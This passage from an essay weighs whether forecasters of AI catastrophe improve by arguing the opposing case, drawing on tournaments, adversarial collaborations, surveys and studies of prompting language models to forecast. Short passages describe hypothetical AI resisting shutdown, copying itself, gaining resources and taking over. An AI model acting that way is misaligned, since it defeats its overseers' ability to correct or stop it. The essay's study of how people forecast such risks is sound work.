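The three catastrophes now add up to 30%. Dividing every probability by 1.3 brings the total back to 100% and the chance of catastrophe to 23%. If the forecaster had split only the catastrophes and left "no catastrophe" at 80%, rescaling to 100% would give 27%. Splitting only "no catastrophe" would give 17%. The forecast depends on which side was split into more scenarios, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

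Detail also makes a single story more convincing, even though each added detail makes the story less likely, because it is one more thing that has to happen. In a talk published by Edge, Tetlock warns against judging a forecast by whether its story is interesting instead of whether it is accurate.

### Experts who imagined too much

Companies hire scenario consultants to make managers less overconfident by having them imagine a wider range of futures and turn each into a full story. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* describes how Tetlock tried this on his experts. When they divided possible futures for Canada and Japan into more and more detailed scenarios, they gave too much probability to too many of them, and their totals passed 100%.

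The foxes, who are usually the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities more than the hedgehogs did. *Mind Wide Open* calls this a "fascinating exception" to Tetlock's main finding. This would make sense if foxes can see how almost any scenario might come about, while hedgehogs dismiss scenarios that don't fit their theory. People who enjoy arguing against their own AI risk forecast are probably more like the foxes.

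Tetlock calls a total above 100% "a warning sign that you're incoherent". A forecaster can then lower the probabilities across the whole set until they total no more than 100%. This restores coherence, but the new numbers may be no more accurate.

A forecaster who spends an evening imagining catastrophes and raises a single forecast from 20% to 30% also gets no warning, because the chance of no catastrophe falls from 80% to 70% and the two still add up to 100%.

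### Assuming the forecast has already failed

A premortem is an exercise in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. A sceptic who gives AI catastrophe a 2% chance could imagine that it is 2101 and the catastrophe has happened, then explain what they missed.

The idea draws on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington on "prospective hindsight", which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. People gave longer explanations, with more specific events, when they treated the outcome as certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. The experiment did not test whether the explanations were correct, although the psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the premortem, later wrote that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

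In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Doing a premortem lowered their confidence more than listing the plan's pros and cons or listing only its cons. That's useful if people tend to be too confident in plans, but the experiment didn't test whether this plan deserved less confidence.

A premortem starts by assuming that a plan has failed. A forecast of 20% can't fail in the same way, so the forecaster has to choose which outcome to assume. Going by Koehler's review, assuming an outcome will make it seem more likely. A premortem is therefore probably more useful for finding overlooked risks and early warning signs than for deciding how much to change the forecast.

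### How some 25-year forecasts turned out

A few people have already made forecasts that took decades to resolve. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change in 40 cases, through secession or disputes between countries.

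The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale. The last column shows the score from using the overall frequency of change as the predicted probability for every case. No forecaster could have done that, because nobody knew the frequency in advance.

| Question | Specialists | Others | Overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
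| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did become nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else.

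Forecasting 25 years ahead isn't hopeless, but Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers after 1997, and anyone following the news that year could have seen that Pakistan was more likely to do so than Sweden. AI changes much faster, and forecasters have no record of past AI catastrophes to compare it with.

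The study's scale was also too coarse to show whether people can tell small risks apart. It went up in steps of ten percentage points, respondents were told to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. A forecaster who put the risk at 0.12% and one who put it at 4% would both have answered zero.

Nobody asked these forecasters to argue against themselves, but their scores suggest how much it could have helped. Bad calibration added only 0.002 or 0.003 to each group's average Brier score, which ranged from 0.034 to 0.097. Becoming less confident would therefore have helped very little, although group figures can hide individual errors that cancel out. To improve much, the forecasters needed to get better at distinguishing countries that would change from those that wouldn't. Listing reasons against quiz answers seemed mostly to make people less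 confident, so that benefit may not carry over.

The gains from averaging seem more likely to carry over. Combining several people's forecasts helped most on 25-year forecasts, and Tetlock and colleagues suggest that disagreement at that range is largely noise. If so, averaging one person's own estimates should remove some of that noise too.

### Checking that the numbers fit together

Forecasters can test their long-range numbers for consistency without waiting for the outcome. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each of *T* periods, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once is:

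1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1% risk every year comes to 63.4% over a century. People who add the yearly risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%.

The 1997 forecasters also estimated the probability that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists' averages were 5% within 10 years, 11% within 25, 29% within 50 and 40% within 100. A constant risk of 5% per decade would give 12%, 23% and 40% for the longer periods, so their averages were fairly consistent with each other.

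Tetlock and colleagues suggest that more coherent forecasters are also more accurate, since nuclear specialists did better on both measures. But the specialists' lead in coherence could be due to chance. Their better record doesn't help with the longer forecasts either, because the other forecasters gave almost the same figures as the specialists for 50 and 100 years, 30% and 42%.

The specialists also scored better on nuclear war partly because they had given it lower probabilities for the first 25 years and no war happened. If there had been a war in that time, they would have scored worse than everyone else. For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters more than the Brier score does for dismissing a catastrophe that then happens. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If a catastrophe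 happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9.

An AI risk forecaster can at least check that their risk estimate for 2050 isn't higher than their estimate for 2100. The compounding formula is less useful, because the risk may be concentrated in the years when AI first surpasses people. A worried forecaster who estimates 20% and a sceptic who estimates 0.12% can both pass every such check.

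### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters to predict what other skilled forecasters will say. The organisers divide people with good forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person's prize depends on the squared gap between their forecast and the other group's median, so the organisers can score a forecast about 2100 as soon as both groups have answered. If you expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, your best strategy is to try to find the right answer yourself.

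Karger and colleagues tested this in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. People in one group could win $100 for getting close to the true figures, and people in another for getting close to superforecasters' predictions. In a third group, the prizes went to people drawn at random.

The first two groups were equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, the group that predicted superforecasters' forecasts did slightly worse than the group that predicted the true figures, but better than the third.

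This shows that reciprocal scoring can get people to make an effort when the target group is good at the task. Superforecasters are good at questions that resolve within a month. But nobody knows whose forecasts for 2100 would make a good target, and accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about catastrophe.

Karger and colleagues' second study shows that forecasters can agree closely with each other and still be inaccurate. In August 2020, two separate teams of skilled forecasters predicted American Covid deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 without a new policy was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

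Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for copying a mistake they expect others to make. Karger and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter if the others have strong records. But before AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters put the chance of that happening at only 2.3%. A forecaster who correctly thought it likely would have earned the best reciprocal score by answering 2.3%.

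A forecaster who thinks of a new objection has a similar problem, because using it helps their score only if the other group has thought of it too. Karger and colleagues answer that if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But the target is the group's median, so whoever finds it also has to convince about half of the others. After the Covid study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

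Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest gains limited to the next one to five years could save a huge number of lives. Their case for using the method on existential risk therefore doesn't depend on forecasting very far ahead.

Reciprocal scoring may be more useful for checking whether someone understands the opposing case, since a person who can't predict what the other side will say probably isn't ready to argue its case. Worried forecasters and sceptics could each predict the other group's median. Karger and colleagues describe a similar proposal, in which forecasters would predict the answers of four schools of thought on China and then combine them into their own forecast.

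### Separating evidence from ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests asking experts the usual question about the probability of a catastrophe, and also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. What Lohn calls Belief is the share of sides you know have a star, which is one in six. What he calls Plausibility is the share that could have one, which is four in six because you know only two are blank. If you guess from the sides you have seen, the probability of rolling a star is one in three.

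An expert can describe AI risk in the same way by dividing a total of 1 between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it. Two forecasters can both say 20% but assign very different amounts to ignorance. Suppose each then finds a new objection that moves 0.05 from ignorance to evidence against.

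| Forecaster | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows very little | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 20% | 10% |
| Knows much more | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 20% | 18% |

The same objection halves one forecast and hardly changes the other. This is a sensible way to think about how far to move a forecast, and it makes forecasters consider both sides. But nobody can measure whether an objection is worth 0.05 or 0.005, and the first forecaster's answer depends heavily on that number.

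The results also depend on how analysts treat ignorance. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32% if the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, but 3% or 4%, depending on the formula, if they represent evidence against catastrophe.

Lohn recommends the method mainly as a better way to think and talk about risk. He accepts that it could be less accurate than asking for probabilities, because people have had less practice with it.

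Arguing against their own forecasts could still help people find out what they disagree about. Lohn shows that a group of sceptics who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group who put it at 25% could both give the evidence for catastrophe the same strength, 0.0005. The sceptics would give the evidence against it 0.4995 and the worried group only 0.0015, with ignorance making up the rest. In that case, the worried group would gain nothing by repeating the arguments for catastrophe, and both groups should discuss why the sceptics think they know so much more.

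## What happened when people who forecast AI catastrophe worked through the opposing case?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together real versions of Lohn's imaginary sceptics and worried experts and given them weeks or months to change each other's minds. Few of them changed their views much either time.

### A tournament that paid for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. According to the recruitment notice, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, participants would receive between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and training in the Good Judgment Project's ten guidelines, which had improved political forecasts.

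In the four-stage tournament, people first forecast alone and later joined teams that discussed each question and wrote up the main arguments on both sides. The organisers paid bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well. They used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030.

The researcher Rose Hadshar and the Institute summarised the AI results. The table gives the final median forecasts. A catastrophe here means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

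| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

After four months of discussion, the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was still eight times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

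Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

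That explanation is plausible, but the findings could have other causes. Somebody who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people should worry little about the next few years and much more about 2100. Worried people may also overestimate how worried others are because they spend time with people who share their concern. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

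Participants may also have argued too little to change anyone's mind. According to comments below the Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and said they had forgotten nearly everything about the question by the time it came. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had wanted to set up calls and doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complicated subjects.

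A survey after the tournament asked people to take one of the other side's main premises for granted. They estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning cheap AI that can do all human work, arrives by 2070. With that assumption, the median rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters who answered the survey and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, so doubts about AGI explain some of the superforecasters' low numbers but only a small part of the disagreement.

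### Eight weeks with the other side

Some critics of the tournament thought the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI. The Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, a joint project by people who disagree, was partly meant to test whether the critics were right. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

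They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Besides extinction, this included a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. (Nobody will be checking that part.)

The project lasted from 1 April to 31 May. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. Before it began, the organisers asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays about how AI could transform the world. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The worried group had no matching course in scepticism, so the project was a better test of whether sceptics would change their views than of whether worried participants would.

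Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with somebody from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. Moderators guided most of the calls and intervened a few times on the project's online forum when people became combative.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
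| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Worried group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the worried group's median fell. The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. A sixth raised a forecast, but just to correct a typing mistake.

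In the worried group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one, but their reasons are weak evidence that working through the opposing case caused the drop. Three cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk, which had become a much bigger topic since the release of GPT-4 that March. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth person had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI taking over without causing one, and the sixth gave no reason.

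So perhaps one or two of the 11 worried participants changed their forecasts because of something the sceptics could have taught them. Participants may have been wrong about why they changed their minds, and may have found it more comfortable to credit the news than an opponent. We can't tell how much of the fall was due to the discussions, because the project had no comparison group that followed the same news without talking to the other side.

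Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the social sciences. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, but they often came away with a more detailed understanding of the problem. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". These scholars had run new studies together and seen the results, while the AI forecasters had only each other's arguments, so it isn't surprising that the forecasters changed their forecasts so little.

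### Stating the other side's case

Participants explained their forecasts and discussed one another's explanations on the forum throughout the project. In a survey at the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments each side had made, which offers a way to check whether the two groups understood each other.

The sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. They also expected people to find ways to control AI. The worried participants gave almost the same list when they described the sceptics' case.

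The sceptics mentioned the worried group's arguments about the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and commercial pressure on companies to be careless. They also mentioned the group's argument from instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

The match wasn't perfect, though. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' version of the worried group's list left out its first argument, that human survival also requires many things to go right. Only one worried participant is quoted as making this argument, but the omission is unfortunate because the argument directly counters the sceptics' point about how much would have to go wrong.

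The sceptics also thought one of the best arguments for worrying was that people should guard against terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely. The worried group mentioned this argument much less. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% doesn't need an argument about unlikely outcomes. The sceptics may have been describing the argument that came closest to persuading them, rather than the one that had persuaded the worried group.

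Most participants were satisfied with the other group, but three of the 11 worried participants were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with the sceptics. Some people also complained that the other side had misunderstood their arguments.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says he has seen no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours, but nobody has tried spending that long.

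The collaboration shows that a forecaster can describe the opposing case well and still keep nearly the same forecast. It is a weaker test of arguing against yourself, because the survey question asked for the other side's best arguments but didn't ask people to assume those arguments were right and make a second estimate. Nobody averaged a first and second estimate either. A worried participant could write an excellent summary of the sceptics' case without believing it.

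### Naming what would change your mind

The project's main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's forecast. The participants and organisers suggested about 250, nearly all about events before 2030. For the most promising, each participant gave the probability that the event would happen and their forecast of existential catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what the forecast would have to be if the event didn't happen.

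They illustrate a good crux with a worried participant who puts the risk at 25%. There is a 20% chance that a certain event happens by 2030. If it does, the participant will lower the forecast to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%. As with any consistent forecast, the two possibilities average out to the present number:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

This crux could cut the forecast by three quarters, but learning how it resolved would improve the expected Brier score by only about 5%. A well-calibrated 25% forecast has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Learning whether the crux event happened would lower that to 0.1787, while knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe would lower it to zero. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic score instead, and found that the median participant's best crux would provide 5.3% of the improvement from perfect knowledge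 in the worried group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

The table gives the groups' median answers about five real candidates. Each figure is a separate median, so the forecasts in a row don't have to average out exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Sceptics: chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected AI alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
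| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war with each other | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| American economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The worried group cared a lot about what alignment researchers would come to think, while the sceptics cared about what superforecasters would. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that if people you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something important. That's reasonable, but if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, nobody will change theirs.

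Whether testers would find dangerous abilities in AI was one of the best questions for bringing the groups together. The sceptics would have raised their forecast tenfold, to 1%, if testers had found them, but they saw only a 1% chance of that discovery. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Economic growth, which often comes up in arguments about AI, made no difference to the median person's forecast on either side.

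Naming a crux, an event that would change the forecast, differs from arguing against yourself because the forecast stays the same until there is new evidence. A worried forecaster who argues themselves down from 25% to 15% will never learn whether that was an improvement. If they name a crux instead, they will find out by 2030 whether the event happened and whether they changed their forecast as they said they would. That gives them some feedback about the crux, but not about catastrophe itself.

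Looking for cruxes can also reveal a mistake immediately. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, gives a crux a 40% chance of happening, and puts the risk at 60% if it does. The last two numbers imply a total risk of at least 24%, so at least one of the three has to change. The forecaster can find this inconsistency without judging whether an objection is any good.

But people can evade a crux if it is loosely defined. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine something harmless that only technically counts. If a borderline case occurs, each can decide that it isn't what they had in mind. Forecasters should therefore write down exactly what would count, and preferably let somebody else decide whether it has happened.

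### A disagreement about timing

The two groups' views were closer than their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked more broadly how likely AI was, within the next thousand years, to cause human extinction, halve the human population, or make life miserable for the people who remain. The sceptics gave these outcomes a combined chance of 30%, and the worried group gave 40%.

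The worried group gave a median forecast of 2045 for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave a median of 2450.

This affects which opposing case is worth arguing. A sceptic who spends an hour arguing that AI could ever be dangerous may already believe it. It would be more useful for them to argue that the danger could come this century. Similarly, a worried forecaster could focus on what might delay it.

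Some of the disagreement comes from broader beliefs about how the world works. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, used language models to break down arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It traced disagreement about existential risk to different beliefs about cause and effect in complex systems, particularly how far people design them and how far their behaviour emerges by itself, and found no significant disagreement about moral values.

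Objecting to one step of an argument won't change beliefs like these much. A forecaster who doubts every long theoretical argument will also doubt the ones they come up with for the opposing case.

### Who should have moved?

The worried group relied heavily on long theoretical arguments. One reader of the Institute's summary suggested that it has to, because it is predicting a break with the past, while sceptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before.

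Another reader replied that this was probably the explanation, but that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader thought the worried group should take its failure to persuade clever sceptics with good forecasting records as a strong sign that its argument wasn't good enough. The reader also thought the superforecasters had less to lose by changing their minds, because people who work on AI safety would find it hard to give up the belief that they may be among the most important people in history.

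But the 38 short-run questions that the Forecasting Research Institute scored in 2025 provide some evidence against the sceptics. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to the results AI actually achieved on four tests.

| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
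| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more on every test. They would have forecast it more accurately if the experts had persuaded them.

But the specialists may simply expect all technology to advance quickly. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. Expecting fast progress made the specialists more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology,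 so it isn't clear how far to trust the same expectation about 2100.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the present trend will continue. Many of the questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits such rules. For short-run accuracy, combining the two sides' forecasts mattered more than working out which side to believe. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, while the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

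Short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to forecasts of catastrophe, but the AI results may still be relevant because much of the disagreement is about timing. Someone who gave a low forecast because they expected slow progress should raise it now that progress has been fast.

The superforecasters' own estimates give a rough idea of how far they should raise their forecast. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. So if they were completely wrong about timing, the risk would be about four times as high, which is still well below the experts' forecast. The rest of the gap depends on what very capable AI would do, and the four tests provide little evidence about that.

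The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to be less worried, which favours the sceptics. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, who were only five people, had a median forecast of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The superforecasters did better than the experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them may already have known one another's views.

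More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Audiences and prizes

Newcomers to AI risk seem to change their views more easily than forecasters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a March 2026 event at Harvard where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

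Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table breaks this down by how much people said they had already heard about the arguments, leaving out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
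| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew the most changed their forecasts the least, which fits the results of the tournament and the collaboration. It also fits Greenwald's suspicion that people weigh opposing arguments fairly only when the arguments are new to them. The drop in the experts' forecasts comes from only two people, so it may mean nothing.

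The share of the audience who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence increased most among people who had known only a little. In their paper, Soares and Kestin interpret the link between changed estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. Perhaps they had, but an hour with a persuasive speaker could make people more confident whether or not he was right. Some may also have felt that they ought to give a higher number. The study had no comparison group, and no second audience heard a sceptic give the talk and Soares raise the objections.

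How researchers ask for a forecast can affect it far more than an hour of argument. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than when they answered in percentages. A member of the Institute's staff, replying to a comment on its announcement, said that the size of the effect surprised the team and that they expected it to be smaller for experts and superforecasters. That is likely, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than nearly all the changes in forecasts during the collaboration.

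At least one funder, a charitable foundation called the Future Fund, has offered to pay for arguments against its own forecast. Hadshar lists the fund's estimate of extinction from AI by 2070 as 5.8%, and the threshold for one of its prizes as 1.4%. Choosing a threshold in advance is a good idea because it stops a forecaster from deciding afterwards that an argument wasn't quite good enough. However, the fund collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, before the contest had finished, so its offer never showed whether paying for arguments can change a funder's mind.

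The tournament, the collaboration and the Harvard event did not randomly assign people to argue against their own AI forecasts. To find out whether arguing the other side changes forecasts, researchers would need to compare people assigned to do it with others who spend the same time on the subject without doing it. Otherwise they could easily mistake the effect of the news for the effect of the exercise, since half of the worried participants who lowered their forecasts in 2023 credited events outside the project.

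## Can a language model supply the opposing case?

A language model can write the case against a forecast in seconds. It also makes experiments easier, because researchers can give it the same question with and without an instruction to argue the other side, and its first answer won't affect its second. A person who had already said 20% would remember it when answering again.

### Models that argue against themselves

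*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a control prompt that just asked for a probability. Four models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after their training data ended, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea by the end of the year. The table shows how some of the prompts changed the average Brier score. Lower scores are better, so a negative number is an improvement.

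| Prompt | What the model had to do | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Base rate first | Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 |
| Pros and cons | List reasons the event was likely or unlikely | −0.009 |
| Premortem | Explain how the event had happened, then how it had failed to happen | −0.008 |
| Self-critique | Explain its reasoning, then look for mistakes | −0.004 |
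| Simulated debate | Write out a debate about the question | −0.003 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | Write five answers, judge each one and pick the best | +0.033 |

The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so most of these changes are tiny. In the main analysis, none of the improvements was distinguishable from chance. In a simpler analysis, which didn't account for all four models answering the same questions, the pros-and-cons and premortem prompts appeared to help, but not after a correction for the number of prompts tested.

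The control prompt also makes self-criticism look better than it should, because it called for only a number, and part of any gain could come from writing out reasoning of any kind. Plain step-by-step reasoning did at least as well as every self-critical prompt.

But the experiment could have missed a useful effect. Given its margin of error, listing pros and cons could have improved scores by as much as 0.020 or worsened them by as much as 0.002. The Good Judgment Project's course improved people's scores by about 0.02 on the same scale in its first year.

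The models' forecasts were also more confident with self-critique. On average, they were 13.4 percentage points from 50% with the control prompt, 15.2 with pros and cons, and 16.5 with self-critique. People, by contrast, tend to become less confident when they list reasons against their answers.

Only one prompt in the table clearly changed accuracy, and it made the forecasts worse. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that these models struggle to propose and judge competing answers at the same time. The prompt also required the model to pick one of its five answers, which loses the benefit of averaging them.

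A second study added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tried longer prompts. None of the prompts clearly helped, and one written by superforecasters made the average score worse by 0.023. With that prompt, the model had to think of two or three statements that would change its forecast if they were true, give new odds for each, and then settle on a final number. This is similar to naming cruxes, except that the model didn't have to give the odds if a statement was false, so it never had to check that its numbers were consistent.

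### Newer models

All of those models date from 2024. *Programming Prescience* (2026) reports that people building forecasting bots now try, with varying success, to give them the habits of good forecasters, including looking for contradicting evidence.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, on 230 events from prediction markets. They told the models to ask "what would have to be true for this forecast to be wrong". They included this consider-the-opposite step both in the version where models can search the news and in the version where they can't, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the step helps. Nobody seems to have run the same models with only that step removed.

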